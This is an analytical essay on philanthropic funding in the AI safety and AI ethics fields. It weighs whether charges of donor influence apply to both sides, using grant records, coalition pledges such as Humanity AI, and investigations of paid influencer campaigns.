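Suppose a doctor who smokes tells a patient that smoking causes cancer. The patient can fairly call the doctor a hypocrite, but smoking still causes cancer. Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Similarly, if a researcher on an Omidyar grant argues that Dustin Moskovitz's money determines which AI risks get studied, her own grant has no bearing on whether she is right. At most, it makes her another example of the problem. Anyone can check her claim against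 grant records and researchers' careers.

The charge of hypocrisy may not be true of the people it targets. A hypocrite excuses herself from a rule she applies to others, but Gebru has worried in public about her own funders, and she objected to effective altruism mainly because of what a particular set of donors believed. She could hold that view and take the Ford Foundation's money without contradicting herself.

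Asking about the critic's donors still has a legitimate use. Suppose a critic tells a senator to ignore the Horizon fellows, whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid, and to listen to her instead because she is independent. The senator may fairly ask who pays the critic. If it is another billionaire with views on AI, the senator has lost that reason for preferring her advice. The answer doesn't affect whether her complaint about the fellows is sound. The question also matters when an audience can't check a critic's claim and has to take her word for it.

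### Does the money discredit nobody?

Other people reason that throwing out the work of all three camps would be absurd, so donors' money can't discredit anyone. Nobody seriously thinks that Joy Buolamwini's measurements of facial-recognition errors become wrong if a foundation paid for the computers.

This shows that rich donors aren't enough to discredit a piece of work, though they can be a good reason to check it. Medical journals, for example, publish trials that drug companies pay for, but they require the authors to name the company, and careful readers then look harder at how the trial was designed.

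The backward argument also doesn't address the charge that donors set the research agenda. Gebru could accept every finding that Open Philanthropy paid for and still complain about the studies that nobody did. Similar pressure on the other camps wouldn't solve this problem, because a question that no rich donor cares about would go unanswered in all of them.

*Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, gives a plausible example. A researcher wants to find out how language models encode racial bias by using interpretability, a set of methods for looking inside a model. Safety researchers have done much to develop these methods, but the project doesn't match the language of the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations formed in 2025, has five focus areas, and none mentions technical methods. So the proposal is too concerned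 with justice for funders like Open Philanthropy and too technical for funders like Humanity AI.

In bradleclerc's view, each side's best argument against the other is also its best fundraising pitch. An ethics researcher who says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also telling the MacArthur Foundation why it should fund her work. A safety researcher who calls ethics work vague is displaying the rigor that Open Philanthropy pays for. Both can be sincere, since grants can favor people who already think this way. The essay connects the idea to *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of co-authorship that found that about 83 percent of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community.

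It's a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. People who disagree about what matters would write fewer papers together whoever paid them, as bradleclerc partly concedes, and the essay doesn't identify a real proposal that both sets of funders turned down. The funders also cross political lines more than the idea of separate pipelines suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, from Moskovitz. It lists grants that year to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, and to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. But general support for an advocacy group is not the same as funding research that combines the two fields, so the gap could still exist.

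If the hypothesis is right, billionaire backing on both sides strengthens the original complaint, because two sets of donors would be narrowing the field and critics had noticed only one.

### The same scrutiny for everyone

The most defensible conclusion is that every side should answer the same questions about its money: who pays, what the donor stands to gain, and what would happen if the donor left. The three camps may give different answers. This conclusion assumes much less than the other two conclusions, since it doesn't require the critics to be dishonest, the donors to be harmless, or the camps to be equally compromised. Linsey McGoey took the same position in her book on the Gates Foundation.

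Asking every group the same questions doesn't require investigating each one equally. A reporter with a month to work would do better to investigate a group that plans to spend $100 million than a watchdog with one employee, whichever side each is on. But a small budget shouldn't exempt a group from scrutiny, because a small group can write a paragraph that ends up in a bill.

Saying "everyone has donors, so let's look into all of them" can also be a lazy way to change the subject, particularly for someone who has just been asked about one donor. A reader can tell by whether the speaker then answers the question about their own side.

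### Safety advocates return the charge

The clearest recent example came from a quarrel on Twitter. On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the company. According to The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria, everyone else loses*, he had joined from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and now did not want to take part in a rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves. His posts had 173 million views by late September. Many critics then attacked AI safety advocates, often claiming that rich donors had paid for the alarm.

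In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated whether attacks on AI safety were honest skepticism about a well-funded network or a coordinated campaign by the industry. He published the analysis on September 25 in Model Republic, an outlet that reports on the politics of AI. With help from AI tools, he ran keyword searches that collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared and which accounts promoted it. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

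All nine had been around for a long time, and all jumped right after Coxon resigned. An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower development probably drew more attention to METR. Johnston concluded that much of the posting and boosting came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, among others. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss fears about safety as industry hype.

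The analysis helps show who was talking, but it can't show how much of the backlash the industry was responsible for, because he searched for accounts that pushed the attacks instead of sampling everyone who discussed Coxon. The sudden jump could reflect a coordinated campaign or many people reacting to the same news. Coxon's supporters also became much louder that week, which can be explained without coordination.

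His version of the symmetry objection is that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He grants that many well-funded groups are trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public, and he writes that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". But he counted only one side's tweets, so he couldn't show that the accusation fits both equally. A fairer test would have included a matching search for the accounts that spread Coxon's warning and their ties to safety donors.

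Two months later the same outlet found better evidence of paid persuasion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shortened links in X posts through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. More than 80 influencers had shared links from at least two dozen AI campaigns, mostly without saying they were paid. Most of the promoted articles took the industry's side or attacked "woke" AI, and three leaned toward safety. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to Marc Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The customers behind most of the campaigns remain unknown. Urban Legend declined to comment.

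Model Republic also has donors. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that Johnston founded and runs, publishes it. When the nonprofit appealed for money in late 2024, it had about $50,000 in the bank and pending grants, and its support had come mainly from individuals. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about a fifth of the $150,000 it requested. Johnston wrote that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk.

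The Midas Project is now more explicit that it refuses contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from those companies' leaders. The rule still allows donations from philanthropists who worry about AI, and Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was one of the donors Gebru named in 2022. The fund's 2026 list doesn't include the Midas Project, so the connection may be small and date from the project's early days. Others can repeat the tweet searches and follow the links regardless of who funded them, but readers who hear that rich donors are behind the critics of AI safety have good reason to want to know about the Midas Project's funding too.

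### The conservative version

Conservative outlets have also used the argument against AI ethics groups. In 2023 Breitbart, a right-wing news site, attacked the groups' funders in an article about Omidyar, Reid Hoffman and George Soros, the hedge fund manager behind the Open Society Foundations. People who make this kind of argument say that liberal billionaires pay people who present themselves as neutral experts on bias or misinformation. They say these experts persuade companies and governments to adopt their definitions, which then determine what an AI system will tell its users.

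The conservative argument has the same structure as Gebru's argument about AI safety, but with different donors and institutions. Both arguments are that a few rich people who share an outlook have funded a set of institutions, and that this has tilted public debate toward the donors' concerns. The conservative version is not meant to defend AI safety, and by 2026 writers on the right were applying it to both fields at once.

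The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes wealthy donors, safety researchers, outside evaluators and subsidized journalists as one self-reinforcing system. In its account, companies commission tests, safety groups publicize alarming results, philanthropists pay reporters to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. Crozier (2026) had made a similar charge a few days earlier in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

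Some of the links are real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $807,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and at least $775,000 for METR, both from Tallinn. A donor who pays for both tests of AI and reporting on AI has unusual influence over what the public hears. But the grants alone don't show that a test was distorted or an article slanted, and the Foundation for Freedom Online relies on people's associations to make that case. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has nothing to do with whether METR measures AI systems accurately.

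Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation and advised an OpenAI program on public participation in setting rules for AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online describes him as a former lobbyist for the censorship of Donald Trump. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning or restoring Trump's account, such as a seven-day delay on posts or a limit on how often he could post. These measures would have been looser than the suspension Facebook had already imposed, though someone who thinks no company should restrict a politician's speech could still object to them.

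The example does support the symmetry objection in one respect, because it suggests that the camps' funding overlaps more than their disputes would imply. Ovadya's foundation works on democratic control of AI, a subject usually associated with the ethics camp, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $338,000 for it from Tallinn, a leading safety donor.

Outlets that make this argument also have to accept it when it applies to their own side. If it's wrong for unelected donors to shape what people believe about AI, that applies to Innovation Council Action and to whoever paid influencers to share an article called "Woke AI Exposed" as part of the campaigns that Model Republic traced.

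### Where the cases may differ

The best answer to the symmetry objection is that the same rule should apply to everyone, but the cases differ. Two judges might each receive $10,000 a month, one from the state as a salary and the other from a company with a case in her court. Both take money from a powerful institution, but the second is more compromised because the company has an interest in her verdict. Similarly, the fact that each side of the AI debate has rich donors proves little. The critic can reply that her objection depends on something besides wealth that is true of AI safety's donors but not of her own side's.

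Billionaire donors may differ most obviously in their financial stake. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may gain or lose money from the rules a grantee proposes, while one who made a fortune in insurance decades ago may have little financial interest in them.

How concentrated a group's funding is could matter as much. Two groups might have the same budget and equally rich donors. If one donor supplies 70 percent of the first group's budget, the group has to worry about that person's opinion, because it may not survive a quarrel with them. If the second group has ten equal donors, it would lose a tenth of its income by falling out with one of them and could probably carry on.

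The camps may also differ in how much they disclose. Readers can take a publicly listed grant into account, but not a payment they never hear about. So a donor who gives more but publishes every grant may mislead people less than one who gives less in secret.

It also matters whether the money helps people spread views they already held or changes what they say, and whether it pays for research or election advertising.

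This answer is risky because no two donors are identical, so a critic who looks long enough will always find some difference that excuses her side. To avoid this, she has to say in advance which differences matter and apply them even when they count against her own funders. They may well count against them, and the differences can also change over time. By bradleclerc's account, many separate universities, government agencies and foundations used to pay for AI ethics, until ten foundations joined forces as Humanity AI in October 2025. A critic who relied on that spread of funders in 2024 would have to check whether it still exists.

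## Two further views: reject all such funding, or judge arguments apart from it

Some critics accept the symmetry objection and apply it to everyone. They think private wealth, including the money behind AI ethics, distorts the whole debate over AI. Others think readers should stop asking who paid for an argument and work out whether it is sound.

### Private money on every side

Timnit Gebru was already worried about donors when she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations, a year after losing her job at Google. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) quotes an essay she wrote for The Guardian that month. She wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also control "big philanthropy" and the government's agenda for AI research, and that antagonizing a potential funder would risk her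 colleagues' jobs as well as her own.

She made an exception for the donors she already had. In The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021), she said she had other funders in mind, since so many "Big Tech billionaires" had gone into philanthropy. That was fair, since most of her donors' fortunes came from outside technology. But in a later interview, *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* (Communications of the ACM), she worried about depending on any of them. Most of DAIR's grants came without restrictions, she said, but she didn't know how long they would last, and she didn't want to "start catering to a specific group of funders". She had therefore applied much of the best-known charge against AI safety's donors to her own side a year before she made it.

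Janet Vertesi, danah boyd, Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky have since built a broader theory on a similar suspicion. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), they argue that investors and companies are using AI to take control of money, chips, data centers and labor, an effort they call the "Project of AI". Vertesi presented the paper in June 2026 at FAccT, a leading conference for AI ethics research. They say public discussion keeps returning to five subjects: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe, and how to regulate it. They call these subjects decoys because they think people who argue about them lose sight of who is gaining power.

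On this theory, the critics also help the industry without meaning to. Suppose a company invites people who might suffer from a biased system to help redesign it. They may make it less biased, but they also take for granted that it will be introduced, and the company still decides where the money goes. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) summarized the point by saying that tinkering with technical features won't make anyone accountable.

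Vertesi and colleagues write that in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, academics who wanted grants and civil society groups that wanted philanthropic support suddenly had to present their work as advancing AI or criticizing it. Foundations and government agencies felt pressure to respond to the "AI moment", and many copied one another for fear of being left behind. If this is right, even a donor with no opinion about AI could change what a nonprofit works on.

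The paper shows that critics can win a rule without reducing a company's power. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which often lets companies assess the risks of their own systems. Another is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 and later went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI. But the paper only asserts that civil society groups had to reframe their work. It contains no grant counts, interviews with applicants or comparison of proposals from before and after ChatGPT, and its only citation on the point is a 1983 theory of why organizations come to resemble each other.

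Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) draws on a February 2023 survey of the fund's grantees and interviews with 11 foundations. Few foundations mentioned AI in their programs, and groups that worked on it mostly had to apply under headings such as democracy or human rights. This is nearly the opposite of what Vertesi and her colleagues describe, although the fund also noticed that excitement over ChatGPT was beginning to interest foundations in AI. Some of the push toward AI also came from grantees. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many more funders ought to see how AI affected the causes they cared about.

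Other evidence supports the paper. The European fund's grantees included established environmental, health and migration groups that were new to AI, and the fund doubted that they could all keep working on it after its grants ended. If they stopped, that would suggest agenda setting. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between community organizations and AI developers, found that a fascination with AI, including in funders' agendas, had shaped the projects. In 2026 Granted AI, a grant-advice company, told nonprofits that a library system or legal-aid group with "a credible AI angle" would suit the Humanity AI coalition well. This is a commercial adviser's interpretation of what the coalition wants, but the theory predicts this kind of advice.

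The larger claim, that criticism strengthens the industry, is harder to test, because on this view discussing AI adds to its importance and ignoring it lets the companies carry on. The facial-recognition research that helped change Amazon's and IBM's plans is hard to reconcile with the theory, since it was technical criticism of the kind Vertesi and her colleagues distrust. They could answer that both companies stayed as powerful as ever. They also say they don't want to belittle such work, and they suggest that critics could look instead at antitrust enforcement, taxes on capital gains, and the investors and boards who direct AI companies.

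Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, applies a similar argument to two open letters from 2026. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Four days later, employees of leading AI companies, with help from two policy nonprofits, published a letter asking the US government to support an international slowdown, which more than 1,300 people signed. Scott thinks both letters lead to a world in which AI is everywhere and a few companies own the most powerful systems. He may be right about ownership, but it's an exaggeration to call these the same future. A real slowdown would cost those companies a great deal, and many people who fear advanced AI care more about when it arrives than about who owns it.

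The theory's own supporters also need money. boyd thanks the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose fortune came from General Motors, and Taylor had a grant from a British public funder. This shows how hard it would be to reject private wealth altogether, even for people who think it has rigged the debate, though it doesn't count against their argument.

### Other ways to pay

Public money is the obvious alternative. Gebru's Guardian essay called for dedicated government funding for independent AI research. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, had gone further in *Nature*, writing that organizations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded", with peer review and openness to civil society, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). Benkler was a director of the center, which was then helping to run the privately funded Ethics and Governance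 of AI Initiative.

Gebru points out a difficulty with her proposal in her own essay. If technology leaders control the government's agenda for AI research, a government grant won't free anyone from their influence. She seems to have kept both concerns. In *Timnit Gebru*, published by Scientific American in July 2026, she said that science must separate its incentives from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place".

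Another difficulty is that public funding can change with elections. On April 18, 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic computer science, announced that it would end grants "not aligned with NSF's priorities", including work on diversity and misinformation. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, put the number of terminated grants at more than 406 in *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025). O'Brien, of the Associated Press, reported that the cuts affected a study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and projects to help people detect deepfakes. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks the terminations, found nineteen new ones in April and May 2026, though the NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025. NSF grants go through peer review, so Benkler's safeguards would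 not have saved these projects.

Safety researchers can't rely on the state either. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop reported. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the British government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation spread by AI.

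The European Union has different problems. One of its programs offered €16 million, split among five priorities, for work that included the rights of people subject to automated decisions. The smallest grant was €75,000, and some of the European AI & Society Fund's grantees didn't apply because of the paperwork. Research institutions usually win the larger science grants. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites an analysis of two decades of EU research funding in which fewer than a third of the AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Public spending can also be hard to follow. In *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains that the EU spreads its AI money across programs with different reporting rules.

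*Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*, a paper from Civitates, a fund that supports civil society groups in Europe, suggests funding such groups with some of the fees and fines that large online platforms pay under the EU's Digital Services Act. Long-term grants from that income would be a steadier source of public money because they would be harder to cancel after one election. But groups that urged regulators to fine a platform might then benefit from the fine, and the platforms would point this out.

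Groups can avoid both government and billionaire money by relying on member dues and small donations. *Tech Won't Save Us*, a podcast critical of the industry, asks its listeners for support because venture capitalists don't pay for critical analysis of technology, according to the notes for its episode *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. This can work for a program with a loyal audience, but it's harder for a laboratory that needs computers and salaried staff. People harmed by a biased system are also often the least able to pay dues. Members can put pressure on a group too. A podcast host who told paying listeners that they were wrong about AI might lose some of them, much as a nonprofit might lose a foundation's funding by disagreeing with it.

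Gebru hoped to earn money by advising organizations on ethical AI. DAIR considered auditing algorithms, although she told Communications of the ACM that it had no concrete plans. Earned income would free DAIR from relying on foundations, but an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client. Only one of the European fund's grantees reported accepting corporate donations, while several did paid consulting. A consulting fee from a technology company can create much the same pressure as a donation.

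A group can also find ways to need less money. Gebru admires Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that builds tools for reviving languages, which set up its own small computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. This approach suits some research very well, but a group with only a small cluster can't test the largest AI models without help from their developers.

Foundations could instead change how they give. The European fund's grantees mainly wanted multi-year funding that they could spend on running costs, because short project grants forced some of them to hire staff on precarious contracts. *Come to us first* recommends letting community organizations help define a program's priorities and measures of success. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the American research institute Data & Society promises never to accept funding that would compromise the independence or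 rigor of its work. The promise is worth having, but the institute itself decides which funding would break it.

Pooled funds put some distance between a donor and a grantee. The European AI & Society Fund drew on 14 foundations in 2023, so no single foundation chose its grantees. However, two-thirds of those grantees also received money directly from at least one of the 14. The pool is also small. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and a record 325 proposals, which works out to about €7,400 per proposal.

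AI companies are offering nonprofits help that many will find hard to refuse. Varela, in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, describes a $150 million Anthropic program that provides nonprofits with trained staff, grants and AI tools. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026) reports that American nonprofits face significant funding cuts and more demand for their services, and that their leaders want foundations to do more. A nonprofit that refused private wealth in 2026 would do so while public funding was shrinking.

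### Judging the argument by itself

People who would set the funding question aside start from the point that a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source for chemistry, but the structure held up when chemists tested it.

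The same applies to money. A critic may use a Coefficient Giving grant to decide where to look for mistakes in a safety researcher's code or data, but the grant isn't itself a mistake. Gebru's objections to large language models deserve the same treatment.

There is also a practical case for this rule. Almost everyone who writes about AI has an employer, a donor, an audience or colleagues to please. A professor in a left-leaning department might find it as awkward to praise a billionaire as a grantee would to criticize one. If each side can dismiss the other by guessing at such pressures, neither has to answer the other's arguments.

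Judging arguments apart from their funding works well against people who use funding to avoid an argument. It doesn't answer the charge that donors set the agenda, because readers can judge only the work that exists.

### Many donors or one government

Defenders of private giving also reply that many competing donors are safer than one state funder. If the only funder rejects a question, nobody studies it, whereas a researcher rejected by one of fifty funders can still apply to the other forty-nine.

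The NSF's cuts are good evidence for this view. The NSF and the National Institutes of Health are separate agencies, but the same administration ended or froze more than 3,800 of their grants in 2025, worth about $3 billion in remaining funds, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. No American foundation can order the others to stop paying for research on bias. The European fund's interviews also support the argument, though less directly. They suggested that a foundation usually moves into technology because one trustee or program manager pushes for it. If so, more foundations mean more chances of finding someone receptive. At one foundation, a manager with a background in computer science was pushing for a broader understanding of technology's effects. At another, a manager worried about disinformation among young immigrants but didn't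 expect to convince the leadership.

However, fifty donors protect dissent only if they decide independently. Vertesi and her colleagues describe funders who copied one another in 2023. The European fund's grantees had 41 philanthropic funders among them but relied heavily on three (Open Society, Bosch and Luminate), especially for running costs. Several grantees were anxious because some of these foundations were reconsidering their strategies. There is even less competition among funders in AI safety, which depends on Coefficient Giving.

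Donors who disagree about AI may also share interests as rich people. Omidyar and Marc Andreessen want very different AI laws, but neither has an obvious financial reason to fund research supporting the higher capital gains taxes that Vertesi and her colleagues recommend. Some wealthy people do campaign for higher taxes on themselves, but adding more billionaire donors would do little to solve the problem.

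The pluralist argument works well against a state monopoly on funding but is weak against public funding in general. A government grant program would add another funder with different interests, which is what pluralists say they want. It could fund research on questions that rich donors ignore, and donors could fund research on questions that the government in power dislikes.

### Claims that readers can't check

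Judging an argument by itself requires a reader who is able to judge it. Readers often can when it is a philosophical argument or a proof, because everything they need is on the page, but they are much less able to judge many claims about AI. Most people can't check Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face hack, because they can't inspect OpenAI's systems, so they have to decide how far to trust Redwood. Redwood's reliance on Coefficient Giving is relevant to that decision, as is the fact that OpenAI chose Redwood.

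Funding can matter without making a claim false. For example, suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent tester passes 95 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If this tester passes the model, the chance that it is safe rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent. Now suppose the tester needs the developer's money and passes half of the dangerous models. A pass then raises the chance to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 percent.

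A bad result from the second tester would still be convincing, because the developer's money gives the tester no reason to raise a false alarm. If the tester fails 5 percent of safe models and 50 percent of dangerous ones, a model that fails has about a 91 percent chance of being dangerous. A tester whose donors fear AI would be under pressure to raise false alarms, so readers should be more careful with its warnings than with its reassurances. These numbers are only an illustration, and it would take studies of sponsorship to show how far funding shifts real findings. But the calculation explains why someone can consider donors without committing the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the source of a claim as proof that the claim is wrong. Here the source only changes how strongly the tester's findings count as evidence.

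The donor matters much less if the tester publishes enough for a rival to repeat the test. A rival with opposite funding is especially useful, because a result both accept is unlikely to be biased toward either donor. Having many funders also helps here, provided some will pay for the dull work of checking. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* found no major philanthropic fund for public-interest AI that required independent evaluation of the systems its grantees deploy.

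Repeating a test can't reveal studies that nobody dared to start. The European fund kept its 2023 survey confidential even from its partner foundations, because grantees feared that discussing their fundraising openly would hurt their chances of getting grants. Being nervous about discussing budgets is different from hiding research, but someone who read only what these groups published would never have learned of that fear.

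Policymakers who have no time to study a group's proposals often go by whether the group is independent. The European fund complained in 2023 that many of them would take the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI for "the civil society view", although Elon Musk's foundation, by the fund's account, supplied most of the institute's money. The fund had its own stake in saying so, since it paid groups that competed with the institute for attention. Officials needed to know about both Musk and the fund to count how many independent groups wanted a pause, but not to judge the letter's arguments.

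## Who pays for AI ethics organizations

Several of the best-known AI ethics organizations take grants from Pierre Omidyar's organizations. This fits the assumption behind the symmetry objection, that AI ethics organizations depend on billionaires' money as AI safety organizations do. But most of the foundations in the field's largest coalition have no living billionaire behind them, and much of the money they have announced doesn't yet have a named recipient.

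### Pledges and grants since 2017

The objection best fits the first big fund, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT. In 2017 Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, two of its four funders, pledged $10 million each. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) gives the fund's total as $26 million, so if both donors paid in full, about three-quarters of the money came from two living technology billionaires.

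Data & Society's *Funder List* still includes the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund among the institute's 2024 supporters. Omidyar's Luminate also funded AI ethics work directly, giving $1.5 million in 2017 to the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization then part of New York University, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute*. The directory has two identical entries for the grant, so the true figure could be $3 million.

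Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, relied much less on living billionaires for the $3.7 million with which it opened in 2021. Three of its five donors, the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, are old endowments. The other two, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center, had living founders, George Soros and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Rockefeller gave nearly $200,000, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), or about 5 percent of the starting money if the $3.7 million includes it.

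A much larger but vaguer announcement followed in November 2023, when Kamala Harris, then the vice president, presented a coalition of ten foundations that would spend $200 million on the responsible use of AI. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reports at one point that the foundations will invest at least that much, and at another that they had already invested it and hadn't said how much more they would give. If the second version is right, the $200 million wasn't new money, and the coalition mainly promised to direct its future grants toward five shared priorities, such as protecting elections and holding companies accountable for bias. That promise could still be valuable.

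Omidyar Network followed in December 2023 with $30 million. Axios' *Scoop* describes this as the first of the coalition's money to go out, so adding it to the $200 million would probably count it twice. The first recipients included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions; Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which holds public forums on AI. Axios doesn't give the amount for each.

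Omidyar Network wanted to use the money to prioritize immediate risks over existential ones. The focus groups it had commissioned to help it choose projects favored the same priority. Omidyar Network was setting an agenda as openly as Coefficient Giving does, though the agenda is nearly the opposite. The money didn't necessarily change what the recipients worked on. Unions, for example, were worried about automation long before Omidyar Network took an interest in it.

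### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. They wanted to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Each foundation makes its own grants, which count toward the pledge if they fall in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Humanity AI also has a shared pool, and the MacArthur Foundation announced that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, would run it.

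It's hard to say how much of the $500 million is new. Six of the ten founders had belonged to the 2023 coalition, and two of those, Ford and MacArthur, had supported AI ethics groups for years. If a foundation relabels a grant it would have made anyway, the grant adds to the total without giving the field more money. The founders call the money new investment, and some of it surely is, since members such as the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations are better known for supporting the arts than for work on technology.

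The MacArthur Foundation was early to name its recipients. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight grants from February 2026, including $2 million each to AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, and $500,000 to Data & Society.

The pool's first grants were announced on May 12, 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Only $8 million of the $18 million in the title had recipients. Ford Foundation's announcement, which has the same title, lists ten grants of $500,000, including one each to AI Now and DAIR, and $3 million for AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society. AI Civics will start by bringing people together in libraries to discuss how communities can have a say over AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call that hadn't started.

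Humanity AI (2026) took applications for that call from September 10 to October 21. It doesn't appear to have named any winners by early December. Each grant will be worth $75,000 to $1 million, so there could be as few as ten.

The hypothetical researcher bradleclerc describes can't find a funder for technical work on racial bias in language models. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* does invite technical work, including audits, data sets and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities, so these foundations are more open to technical methods than their five broad areas suggested. But the call excludes projects that are mainly research, and it requires that the people AI affects set the goals and lead the work. The researcher would probably have to redesign the project around a community group or look for another funder.

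A little over a year after the launch, the $10 million from MacArthur and the $8 million from the pool come to $18 million, less than 4 percent of the pledge. This is a minimum, because the other nine founders make grants too. In October 2025, for example, Ford approved $710,144 for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. These figures are amounts awarded, which foundations often pay in installments. Ford's grant to the league runs until August 2027.

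A slow start doesn't mean the founders will break their promise. Humanity AI had no executive director until July 2026, when it hired Beth Goldberg, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). She had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google. But the $500 million is planned spending, not the AI ethics camp's current budget. Even if the founders spend all of it on schedule, it will average $100 million a year, and Coefficient Giving committed more than $300 million to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone.

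Much of the money also goes to groups that few people would place in the AI ethics camp. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society together received $6.5 million of the $18 million. Other recipients include the Council on Foreign Relations, a project on AI in higher education, and the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and several other technology companies founded in 2016. The partnership is an odd choice for a coalition that wants to curb developers' influence, though it also includes academics and civil society groups.

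### Whose fortunes they were

The ten founders of Humanity AI got their money in very different ways.

| Founder | Original source of the money | Is a living donor still involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Doris Duke Foundation | Tobacco and electric power | No. Doris Duke died in 1993 |
| Ford Foundation | Cars | No. Henry Ford died in 1947 |
| Kapor Foundation | Lotus, a software company | Yes, Mitch Kapor and his wife, Freada Kapor Klein |
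| Lumina Foundation | A nonprofit's sale of its student-loan business | There was no personal donor |
| MacArthur Foundation | Insurance and real estate | No. John MacArthur died in 1978 and Catherine in 1981 |
| Mellon Foundation | Banking, oil and aluminum | No. Andrew Mellon's children set it up, and both have died |
| Mozilla Foundation | The Firefox web browser | There was no personal donor |
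| Omidyar Network | eBay | Yes, Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam |
| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | Hewlett-Packard, a computer company | No. David Packard died in 1996, though his family has remained involved |
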